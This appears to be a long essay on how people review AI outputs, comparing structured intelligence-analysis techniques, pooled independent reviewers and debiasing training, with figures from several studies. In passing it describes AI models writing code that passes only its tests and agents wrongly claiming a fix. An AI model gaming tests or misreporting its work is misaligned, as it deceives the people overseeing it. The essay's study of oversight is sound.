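| Argue the other side | Makes the best case for the opposite verdict | Groupthink (the pull towards agreement in a group) | One lawyer has to argue against filing a machine-written brief that the others like |
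| Imagine failure | Supposes that the output has already caused harm and explains how | Overconfidence | The reviewer imagines that a database update has lost customer records and lists possible causes |
| Use a checklist | Answers the same questions every time | Selective attention | For each citation, the reviewer checks that the source exists and that it supports the claim |
| Judge first | Records an answer before seeing the AI's | Anchoring and automation bias | A pathologist estimates the share of tumour cells before the software shows its figure |
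| Score the parts first | Rates separate qualities before giving an overall verdict | Halo effect (one good quality raising the scores for others) | A rater scores a chatbot's accuracy and completeness before choosing an overall mark |

Checking assumptions can involve much more than listing them. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps and considered what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They also looked for signs that the assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it. Checking for outdated assumptions is useful with AI-written code, because a model may rely on an old version of a software library.

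The best-known way to compare explanations is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the reviewer scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the one the evidence contradicts least. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the reviewer choose between them. The National Research Council gives the example of a country putting its forces on alert, which it might do to start a war or to prevent one. Similarly, a patch may pass its tests because it fixes the bug or because the model wrote code that works only for those tests. Rerunning the tests won't show which is true, but trying a new input might.

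Davis considers this kind of challenge the main protection against psychological traps that catch even good analysts, according to the preface to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*. One devil's advocate can argue the other side, or each side can have its own team. Artner and colleagues found one CIA paper that used two teams without making clear whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise. Readers need to know which it was, because real disagreement among experts is itself a reason for doubt.

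Imagining failure gives reviewers a list of things to check, but it doesn't tell them whether anything is wrong. In one exercise that Artner and colleagues describe, analysts from several US agencies assumed that a harmful event had occurred and worked out what could have triggered it, when, and who could have been responsible. They did not estimate how likely the event was. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks of seven ways a database update could fail must still find out whether any of them applies.

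Judging first is practical only when the reviewer can answer the question alone with reasonable effort. A pathologist can estimate a percentage quickly, but a programmer is unlikely to write 2,000 lines of code to check 2,000 lines from an AI. The programmer could instead, for example, write down what the program should do with five difficult inputs before reading the code.

Scoring the parts first has a similar weakness. A rater who has read the whole answer and liked it may give it high marks for everything. Having one person check the facts and another judge the style would keep the scores more independent, but it would take more people.

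### How structure can fail

Reviewers may complete the steps without thinking. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises". A reviewer can write "no risky assumptions" beside every patch in a few seconds, and the record will look as complete as one from a careful review.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes reviews in Australia and Poland that had become a formality. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated matching of income records to find supposed overpayments of welfare. Staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. In Poland, employment advisers could overrule a system that sorted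 job seekers into three categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

More steps would probably have done little good in either case. The EDPS agrees that human oversight must be "carefully structured", but it adopts four conditions for effective oversight that go beyond procedure. Overseers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. A well-designed form can provide the first two, but it can't give an adviser the authority to overrule the system if a manager forbids it, or make staff careful when their targets reward speed.

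Structure also takes time. Almost everyone interviewed for the RAND report said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Supporters reply that using them early can save time later in editing and in getting colleagues to agree. This may be true of a report that takes weeks, but a permission prompt has no later editing stage. A two-minute procedure for 200 prompts would take six hours and 40 minutes. Companies will therefore need to decide which actions could do serious harm and reserve the longer procedures for those.

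A list can also draw attention away from faults that aren't on it. A reviewer with five questions about citations may check every one and not notice that the brief leaves out the strongest opposing case. Some critics in the RAND report similarly complain that the techniques cannot cover every variable in a complex problem or adapt to rapid change. AI models also change quickly, so a checklist written for one model's errors might not cover the typical errors of its successor, even as reviewers go on completing it. An open question at the end, such as "What else could be wrong?", may help a little, but it still relies on the reviewer's own attention.

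A long checklist can lower the threshold for rejecting an output. Suppose it has ten questions, and for each one the reviewer wrongly reports a fault in 2% of sound outputs. If these mistakes are independent and a single reported fault means rejection, the reviewer will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of sound outputs.

Finally, a procedure can increase confidence without improving accuracy. A reviewer has to judge what goes in each cell of a table of evidence, and another reviewer might fill it in differently, so splitting one judgement into 20 smaller ones can add noise. The completed table still looks objective, and the reviewer's manager may see 20 careful entries and decide that a second opinion is unnecessary.

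### How far analysts use the techniques

Artner and colleagues looked for signs of structured techniques in three small sets of US intelligence papers.

| Papers | Number reviewed | Number using a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
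| Total | 63 | 18 |

Ten years after the reform law, fewer than a third of the papers showed any use of a technique. The figure for all intelligence papers may be even lower, as the researchers chose CIA assessments partly because the agency puts particular weight on these techniques and analysts seemed most likely to use them in longer papers. Some analysts may have used a technique early in their work without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, since nearly all had a note explaining how the analysts worked.

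Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios. Only one was built around a check of assumptions, and none openly used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), although Artner and colleagues list it among the most common techniques. Analysts seem to have preferred techniques that produce publishable material, such as scenarios, which can fill half a paper. A check of assumptions may add nothing to the text if the assumptions hold.

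The papers that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes and usually separated assumptions from judgements more clearly. The wider range is almost guaranteed, because a paper with alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome. Artner and colleagues also relied on their own opinion of each paper's quality and did not check whether its conclusions proved correct. They present the review as a trial of a method and don't claim that the results apply to intelligence papers in general.

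The results are also hard to apply to AI outputs. Intelligence analysts distinguish "puzzles", which have an answer that enough evidence would reveal, from "mysteries", which depend on events that have not happened yet. All 18 papers were mainly about mysteries, such as a country's political future, whereas checking whether a patch works or a citation is real is a puzzle. Artner and colleagues suggest that diagnostic techniques, such as checking assumptions, would suit puzzles better than scenarios do, but they had no examples to examine.

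The agencies had done little to find out whether the techniques worked. Heuer observed in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the task or the money to test them systematically. In 2014 the people Artner and colleagues interviewed still knew of no agency that routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made. Agencies did grade samples of finished papers, but they did not grade them for accuracy or look specifically at the techniques.

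Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a known error in thinking and appears to succeed. This is a reason to try a technique, but confirmation bias can distort people's judgement of whether it succeeds. The few experiments that Artner and colleagues found had mixed results. In two that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in 2005, for example, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

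That reply is part of a broader defence by practitioners, who say that accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values the techniques for what they make visible. A commander who can see the assumptions, uncertainties and rejected alternatives can judge how far to trust an assessment. Artner and colleagues compare an analyst who works this way to a football scout, whose job is to help the coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score.

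Practitioners also value the insight they gain from working through a problem together. Borg and Gustafson conclude that using the techniques creatively and collaboratively can make analysis more rigorous. They draw on the teaching of Norwegian specialists, comments from Ukrainian officers and research in British intelligence. This is useful evidence about how professionals experience the techniques, but people who have put effort into a method may overrate it.

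The defence is weaker for most output review, where the person who relies on the verdict mainly needs it to be right. A developer gains little from a clear account of why a colleague approved a faulty patch, unless someone reads the account in time to catch the mistake. The account will not always be clear, either. Most scenario papers in the RAND sample did not explain how the analysts arrived at their scenarios.

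Researchers could easily test whether a written record helps the next reader. They could plant errors in a set of outputs, then give one group of second reviewers only the first reviewer's verdicts and another group the verdicts along with the first reviewer's assumptions and reasons. If the record helps, the group that saw the reasons should catch more of the errors that the first reviewer missed, without rejecting more of the sound outputs.

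## The case for combining several independent judgements

A second reviewer can also help without seeing anything the first one wrote. Training and structured procedures are meant to make each reviewer better. A third approach is to assume that reviewers will still make mistakes and to collect several separate judgements of the same output, so that one person's mistake need not decide the result.

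The best-known advocates of combining independent judgements are Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* recommends it as part of "decision hygiene". In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, they compare decision hygiene to washing your hands, which protects you even if you don't know which germs are on them. Similarly, a company that averages three reviewers' scores doesn't need to know which of them is tired or unusually strict about style. Thunderguy's *Noise*, a reader's review, mentions other steps, including comparing cases with each other instead of scoring each one on an absolute scale, and withholding information that judges don't need and that could bias them, even if it is accurate.

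Frustration with intelligence agencies led some researchers to a similar view. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain that the agencies relied on the common sense of prestigious insiders instead of testing training and techniques that may be making analysis worse. As an alternative, Mandel and his colleague Christopher Karvetski have tested statistically correcting and combining analysts' estimates after the analysts finish.

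### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose several reviewers score an output out of 100. Each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n reviewers' scores then has a variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of the average of n reviewers' scores is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². If σ is 10 points and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of four reviewers has a standard deviation of 5 points. If ρ is 0.3, it is 6.9 points, and adding more reviewers can't reduce it below about 5.5, so four independent reviewers give a more precise average than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.3. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If all the reviewers score confident prose two points too high, their average will be two points too high.

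Reviewer A from the earlier example, who makes accept-or-reject decisions, misses 40% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If a second reviewer has the same error rates and either can reject an output, the pair accepts a faulty output only when both miss it. This happens for 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of faulty outputs if their misses are independent, and for 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28%, if their misses correlate at 0.5. The share of sound outputs wrongly rejected rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, if the reviewers' false alarms are independent.

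The table shows what several rules would do with 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty.

| Rule | Faulty outputs caught (of 50) | Sound outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 95 |
| Either of two can reject, independent errors | 42 | about 180 |
| Either of two can reject, errors correlate at 0.5 | 36 | about 138 |
| Both of two must reject, independent errors | 18 | about 10 |
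| Majority of three, independent errors | about 32 | about 27 |

Letting either of two reviewers reject an output catches as many faulty outputs as telling one reviewer to be more suspicious, but with fewer sound ones rejected. An independent pair catches 42 faulty outputs and rejects 180 sound ones. To catch 42 alone by lowering the threshold for rejection, Reviewer A would have to reject about 280 sound ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers, the advantage is much smaller. The pair catches 36 faulty outputs and rejects 138 sound ones, while A alone could catch 36 by rejecting about 162.

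When either of two reviewers can reject an output, correlation between their errors reduces both catches and false alarms. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) explains why, using two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both judgements are wrong 4% of the time and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If the errors always coincide, both figures are 20%. A fault gets through only if both reviewers miss it, so shared errors let more faults through. One mistaken reviewer is enough to cause a false alarm, so false alarms are less frequent when errors are shared.

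*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for majority voting to work: individuals must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment did not meet the first condition, since only 13.6% refused the dangerous command. If three such testers decided independently, a majority would refuse it about 5% of the time, less often than one tester alone, while at least one of the three would refuse it about 35% of the time.

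Combining judgements can also add knowledge that a single reviewer lacks. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes this benefit from cancelling out random errors. In the red-teaming example, an annotator who can program and one who knows the history of the country in question would each catch fabrications that the other would probably accept.

### Keeping judgements independent

In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), Kahneman calls independence the "real deep principle" of decision hygiene. Reviewers should therefore work alone and record their verdicts before seeing or discussing anyone else's. Kahneman also wants people with different backgrounds and sources of knowledge, because reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they learned the job the same way.

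In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), combined votes were more accurate than single judges, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate in which AI models argued for each side, and chose again. About half held a false belief about the topic at the start, so initial accuracy was low. After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for single judges, from 43.1% to 62.5% for majority votes, and from 45.8% to 65.3% for votes weighted by confidence. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from answers they had already collected.

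Discussion did not make people more accurate. In groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, 63.0% of members were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. In panels of three copies of one AI model, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when the judges had to agree. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

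Reviewers who never meet can still lose their independence if they see the same AI suggestion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI advice as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult the same authoritative source. Suppose an AI checker overlooks 20% of faults. Each reviewer misses 10% of the faults it flags and 80% of those it overlooks. A reviewer who sees the checker's verdict first will miss 24% of faults overall, compared with 40% without the checker. But two such reviewers will both miss 13.6%, not much less than the 16% that two independent reviewers would both miss without it. Nearly all the faults that get past them will be ones the checker overlooked.

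However, showing reviewers the same AI suggestion doesn't always make their errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, grouped people's individual answers into artificial panels. Without AI help, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%, but majority votes would have reached 75.6% if errors had been independent. With AI help during the task, individuals reached 75.5% and majority votes 82.6%, much closer to the 84.9% expected from independent errors. The AI probably corrected mistakes that many people were making, leaving errors that varied more from person to person. A shared suggestion is most dangerous when reviewers' own errors are fairly independent, or when the AI fails on the same cases as they do.

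*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that although a private first judgement can preserve extra information, early advice can supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. For example, a reviewer who has no idea whether a medical claim is true contributes little by guessing independently.

### Combining estimates instead of structuring them

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked people acting as analysts to estimate the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Neither analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) nor a method that applies Bayes' theorem in steps improved their accuracy, but two statistical corrections that the researchers applied afterwards made the estimates much more accurate.

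Aggregation combines several people's estimates, while "coherentization" adjusts one person's estimates until they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a patch fixes a bug, a 30% chance that it only hides the bug and a 30% chance that it does nothing. Only one of these can be true, but the figures add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 50%, 25% and 25%. This is the simplest adjustment, and it needs no further work from the reviewer.

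ACH also seems to have made the combined estimates worse. A later article, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), reports that averages of people's estimates were more accurate before they used ACH than afterwards, and that the gap grew with the size of the group. The variance formula suggests an explanation. Averaging over a larger group leaves less noise, so a technique that pushes everyone's estimates in the same direction does relatively more damage. ACH users did tend to share one such error, which was to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent. A code reviewer would make the same mistake by treating two passing tests of the same line as separate reasons to trust a patch.

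Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also found, in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, that adjusting and averaging intelligence analysts' estimates greatly improved accuracy. Giving more weight to people whose estimates are coherent can help further, but Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) caution that it sometimes reduces accuracy.

These results don't apply directly to most output review. Participants in the 2020 experiment were given numerical evidence and told it was perfectly accurate, whereas reviewers have to find the evidence in the output. Reviewers also usually accept or reject an output instead of giving a probability. A company that wanted to average their judgements would have to ask them how likely each output is to be faulty.

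Research on quality scores is closer to what raters of AI answers do. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people with postgraduate training to score 64 practice intelligence reports, using a detailed rubric that US intelligence officials had developed from the ODNI standards. The raters first spent two hours learning to apply the rubric consistently, but the reliability of a single rater's score was still only 0.37. Averaging scores raised the reliability to 0.50 with two raters, 0.61 with three and 0.90 with all 15.

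Removing one troublesome criterion, about the use of visual information, raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, almost as high as that of six raters using the full rubric. Better structure can therefore reduce the need for extra raters. However, these figures measure how much the raters agreed, not whether their judgements were accurate.

### Double review of scientific studies

Researchers already use double review in systematic reviews, which gather all the relevant studies on a question. They screen large numbers of titles and abstracts and may never notice if they exclude a relevant study. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the usual recommendation is for two people to select studies independently.

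*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If a pair misses a study only when both people do, independent errors would have given 1.8%, so the screeners' errors were close to independent. Wrongly keeping an abstract does little harm, because someone will read the full paper and can still exclude it, but a false alarm about an AI-written patch may take a developer an afternoon to investigate.

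Screening by one person takes about 60% less time than screening by two, and the benefit of a second person varies widely. Across earlier comparisons, single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, which gives these figures, also cites an analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

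Reviewers can save some work by having the second person check only some of the items. *Performing rapid reviews* recommends a second check of all the studies the first person excluded, since any missed studies will be among them. For AI outputs, the equivalent is a second check of everything the first reviewer accepted. In the example of 1,000 outputs, Reviewer A accepts 875, so this would save only 125 reviews. Limiting the second check makes more sense where the first reviewer rejects a lot, or where a company double-checks only actions that could do serious harm.

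*The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a way to get a majority vote with fewer human reviews. A person and a machine judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If the machine and both people had Reviewer A's error rates and made independent errors, the second person would have to review only 195 of the 1,000 outputs. People would do 1,195 reviews in total, and the verdicts would be the same as those of a full panel of three. The same principle applies when an arbiter settles disagreements between two red-team annotators.

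### Shared blind spots

The savings from using a machine reviewer depend on whether it misses different faults from the other reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how far AI reviewers' misses overlap. With help from an AI model, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The reviewers were general-purpose AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and without the commercial tools, the general-purpose models caught 91 between them.

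Using different models helped because they caught different errors, while running the same model again found nothing new. But the models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the 11 systems in Litvak's results would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Adding more reviewers of the same sort would probably not have helped.

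Litvak did not measure false positives, so the study can't show whether pooling improved the systems' ability to tell errors from sound text. The 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many were probably duplicates, and some may have identified real faults in the original papers, but somebody would have to check them. An AI model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. The result shows that partly correlated reviewers can catch more together than the best one alone, but not how many people a company should assign to each output.

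Better reviewers may also gain less from working in groups than their individual accuracy suggests. Beaumaster and Schrater tested how well AI models infer what their teammates are doing in cooperative tasks. The individual error rate was 32% for a weaker model and 11% for a stronger one. The chance that three copies of the same model would all misread the same teammate was 16% for the weaker model and 9% for the stronger one. If the stronger model's copies had made errors independently, that chance would have been 0.15%. The stronger model's mistakes were mostly ones that every copy made. Human judgements showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

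A company can check for shared blind spots by planting errors and counting how often reviewers miss the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 40% of the planted errors, and 35% are missed by both, a third reviewer with the same background is unlikely to help much. A specialist from another field, or someone assigned only to look for omissions, might help more.

### Verdicts without reasons

A combined verdict may be accurate but hard to use. If two of three reviewers reject a patch, the programmer can't tell from the vote what to fix, and a commander can't tell from an average probability of 62% which assumption to question. Supporters of structured techniques value them partly because they leave a record of the reasoning.

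Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* describes a platform on which groups of analysts reason together and draft a report using a structured technique. In the version that produced the reports for Marcoci and colleagues, people wrote their own analyses, then commented on and rated each other's. The highest-rated analysis became the template for the group's report. The report gives the reader an argument, but the comments and ratings expose people to one another's views, so their final judgements are no longer independent. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, likewise want probability forecasts to complement structured techniques rather than replace them.

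The conflict is easier to resolve in output review, because a reviewer who rejects something can usually point to a specific fault. Each reviewer could record a verdict and a short reason before seeing anyone else's. If one reviewer objects that a citation doesn't support a claim, another can check the source. The company keeps the benefit of independent searches, the author learns what to correct, and the check removes some of the false alarms that come from letting any reviewer reject an output.

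## Whether training lasts and carries over to real reviews

A checklist is in front of the reviewer at every review, and a second reviewer checks each output afresh, but a trained reviewer has to remember the training, perhaps months later, while judging an output that looks nothing like the exercises. Supporters of training believe that the effects of a good course can last and carry over to different tasks. Supporters of structure doubt it, and this is the first point where the two sides disagree.

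### Measuring what remains

Retention is how much of a training effect remains after a delay. Testing the same people twice isn't enough to measure it, because people get better at a test by taking it. An untrained group has to take the tests too:

retention = (gap between the groups at follow-up) / (gap between the groups straight after training)

Suppose untrained reviewers miss 40% of planted errors and trained reviewers miss 30%. Three months later, the trained group misses 35% and the untrained group still misses 40%. The gap has halved, so retention is 50%. Retention would also be 50% if the trained group still missed 30% and the untrained group had improved to 35% with practice, even though nobody had forgotten anything.

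When an effect seems to fade, much of the change can come from the comparison group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) analyses an experiment on correcting people's misconceptions through conversations with an AI. Over two months, the advantage of people who received a correction over those who had a neutral conversation shrank by 15.8 points, but about 62% of the shrinkage came from changes in the neutral group. Uneven dropout can also distort the comparison. After two months, 80% of the neutral group remained in the experiment, compared with 88% of one of the groups that had received a correction.

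Training transfers if it works on tasks and in settings other than those of the course. Korteling and colleagues use "near transfer" for success on new test questions that resemble the exercises. They use "far transfer" for better behaviour in different, realistic conditions, on a test that people don't recognise as one. For reviewers who learn to find planted errors in short patches, a new set of short patches would test near transfer, while a faulty patch hidden in next month's ordinary work would test far transfer.

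Kahneman's objection that nothing prompts people to use their training concerns far transfer. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) draws on research into how people learn to check claims. It cites experiments that support his objection, and one that counts against it, in which people learned a statistical rule in one subject and used it in another.

### The game and video experiments

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that tested debiasing after at least two weeks or in a realistic new setting. They screened 52 articles and excluded 29 that did not properly investigate ways of reducing cognitive bias. Of the other 23, six tested only near transfer and five tested neither retention nor transfer. The remaining 12 articles contain 17 experiments, all of which tested retention. Only one, the motor-racing case at HEC Paris, also tested far transfer.

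Eleven of the 12 articles concern games or videos, and many of the experiments belong to a single IARPA research programme. The games focus on six biases that matter in intelligence analysis, including confirmation bias and anchoring but not automation bias.

Within this narrow range, training effects often lasted. In one experiment by Dunbar and colleagues (2017), bias scores eight weeks after a game did not differ significantly from scores immediately after it. Veinott and colleagues found that their game still reduced all three of its target biases after eight weeks. Clegg and colleagues (2015) still found effects on two biases after 12 weeks.

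Other effects faded sooner. Lee and colleagues (2016) found that a slideshow and a game each lost a significant part of their effect within four weeks, but the effect lasted in people who received both. Aczel and colleagues (2015), who used more conventional training, found no lasting improvement in any single bias after four weeks. Debiasing training does not always wear off within weeks. A bigger problem than fading is that none of the 17 experiments followed people for longer than 12 weeks or through their normal work.

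Videos were especially ineffective against confirmation bias. Three articles report that a video had no effect on it, while a game reduced it. In one of these, by Shaw and colleagues, viewers became slightly more biased after the video, though the change could be due to chance. The video that Morewedge and colleagues tested reduced the bias slightly.

Games did not always remain more effective than video. Rhodes and colleagues (2017) compared several games with a video on the same biases. Four of the five games in their first experiment did better than the video after eight weeks, but none of the three in their second did after 12 weeks.

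Rhodes and colleagues also showed some people a video unrelated to bias. These people were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it, presumably because they had practised on the test. They improved less than people who played the games, but their improvement means that some of the lasting benefit in experiments without an untrained group, including those by Morewedge and colleagues, probably came from the testing.

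Korteling and colleagues point out that the questions used to measure anchoring in two of the articles, including the one by Morewedge and colleagues, were so inconsistent with each other that the scores are meaningless. They conclude that the experiments can't show whether training reduces anchoring. The apparently lasting effects on anchoring that Morewedge and colleagues reported are therefore no reason to expect a trained pathologist to resist the software's first figure.

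### The value of a second session

Six of the articles compared playing a game once with playing it twice. Two are by Clegg and colleagues, two by Dunbar and colleagues, one by Bessarabova and colleagues, and one by Veinott and colleagues.

| Article | Last test | What a second session added |
|---|---|---|
| Clegg and colleagues (2014) | 8 weeks | Less confirmation bias at the last test, but not immediately; nothing for two other biases |
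| Clegg and colleagues (2015) | 12 weeks | A benefit that appeared only at the last test, mainly for social projection |
| Dunbar and colleagues (2014) | 8 weeks | Possibly less confirmation bias, but results varied between test sites |
| Dunbar and colleagues (2017) | 8 weeks | Less confirmation bias; nothing for the fundamental attribution error |
| Bessarabova and colleagues (2016) | 8 weeks | A smaller bias blind spot immediately, but no advantage at the last test |
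| Veinott and colleagues | 8 weeks | Nothing |

The benefit is clearest for confirmation bias. In both experiments by Clegg and colleagues, players returned for a second session 7 to 12 days after their first, and the extra benefit showed up only weeks later. A company that tested its reviewers on the day of the second session might therefore wrongly conclude that the session had not helped.

### How much one far-transfer test can prove

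Korteling and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that debiasing training substantially improves real-life decisions. They suspect that people learn a "trick" for a certain kind of problem without changing their underlying way of thinking. The HEC Paris students, for example, may have learned to look for evidence against a hypothesis whenever someone gives them one. That trick would still be useful to a reviewer who remembered to use it, since reviewing is largely a matter of testing the claim that an output is sound.

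They misread the HEC Paris result. They say that training transferred for about 19% of the students and call this a low number, but 19% is the relative fall in wrong decisions. The absolute fall was only about 13 percentage points. Whether that is too small to matter depends on how much harm the errors do. If each wrong approval could destroy a customer's data, preventing 13 of them per 100 decisions would easily justify an hour's training.

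Korteling and colleagues also argue from theory that many biases arise from the way the brain processes information, which training can't change. They recommend changing the conditions in which people decide, for instance by using checklists. The theory may be right, but it doesn't replace evidence about either approach. The shortage of far-transfer tests leaves the value of training uncertain, but it doesn't show that checklists work better.

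### Half the effect after six months

*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) ran a longer test in Spanish schools, using a workshop on causal illusions, which are beliefs that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. A reviewer risks this error when an agent restarts a server, the fault disappears, and the agent reports that it has found the solution, because the fault might have cleared up by itself.

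The workshop took about 90 minutes. Instructors first persuaded pupils that a metal ring improved their mental and physical performance, and about 90% came to believe it worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained which comparisons would have exposed the deception.

Afterwards, pupils played a doctor who decided whether to give a drug to each of 40 patients and saw who recovered. In one problem the drug was useless, and 75% of patients recovered with or without it. In the other, it raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. Pupils who had merely become more sceptical would also have underrated the drug that worked, so the second problem provides a check that was missing at HEC Paris.

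In the main study of 1,668 pupils in 40 schools, researchers randomly chose which classes took the workshop before the test. Trained pupils rated the useless drug much lower than untrained pupils did, but both groups rated the effective drug about the same. The workshop seems to have improved pupils' judgement without making them suspicious of everything.

Six months later, Martínez and colleagues tested 353 pupils in 10 of the schools. The new task had the same structure but a different story, in which an injection might make evil aliens harmless. They calculate that 51% of the original effect remained.

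The study's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen trained pupil was less taken in by the useless treatment than a randomly chosen untrained pupil about 74% of the time just after the workshop and about 63% of the time six months later, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The article reports the two results as effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.27 and labels them d, but they match a rank correlation, which is a smaller number than d for the same effect.

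The follow-up is weaker evidence than the main study. The original control classes had taken the workshop after their first test, so Martínez and colleagues needed new untrained pupils. They found 96, in schools that had at least one further class in the same grade. The 257 trained pupils were only 15% of those in the main study, mostly because the follow-up was limited to suitable schools, not because pupils dropped out. Martínez and colleagues don't describe randomly choosing which classes stayed untrained. Unlike the new pupils, the trained pupils had also taken a similar test before.

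The training had a less lasting effect on how the pupils gathered evidence. To find out whether a drug works, it helps to give it to about half the patients and withhold it from the rest. Untrained pupils gave the useless drug to 65.5% of patients and trained pupils to 52.8%. At the follow-up, the figures were 65.5% and 60.2%, so more than half of the difference had disappeared. A reviewer whose training fades in this way might still know that a fault can clear up by itself but no longer check whether it did.

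Some training has lasted even longer. *Verification Learning Theory* cites two 2020 studies, by Nsangi and colleagues and Semakula and colleagues, in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for assessing claims about medical treatments. The rules still helped them a year later. By contrast, the effects of training against misinformation faded within weeks or months where researchers measured their duration. Specific rules may be easier to retain than a general habit of vigilance. The frequency-tree experiments that Mandel cites, where gains lasted up to three months, fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

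### Trained doctors and faulty advice

People who use AI at work increasingly receive "AI literacy" training, which covers what the systems can do, how they fail and how to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

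Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with partly faulty advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For their leading diagnosis, physicians in the first group earned 90.5% of the available marks and those in the second earned 76.1%. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did.

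The average covers all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points per faulty case. Some of it could have come from physicians who noticed an error and then distrusted good advice on another case, but the overall scores don't show how much.

It is also unclear how much harm the bad advice did. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the main score includes points not only for the final answer but also for plausible alternative diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps. Good advice helps with all of these. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error, and so showed no automation bias, could still score lower than a colleague with error-free advice because they had less help.

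*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan, suggests that the lost help could be substantial. Trained physicians scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they seem not to have used some of its good advice. The two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, but the trial with planted errors needed a third group without AI to show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

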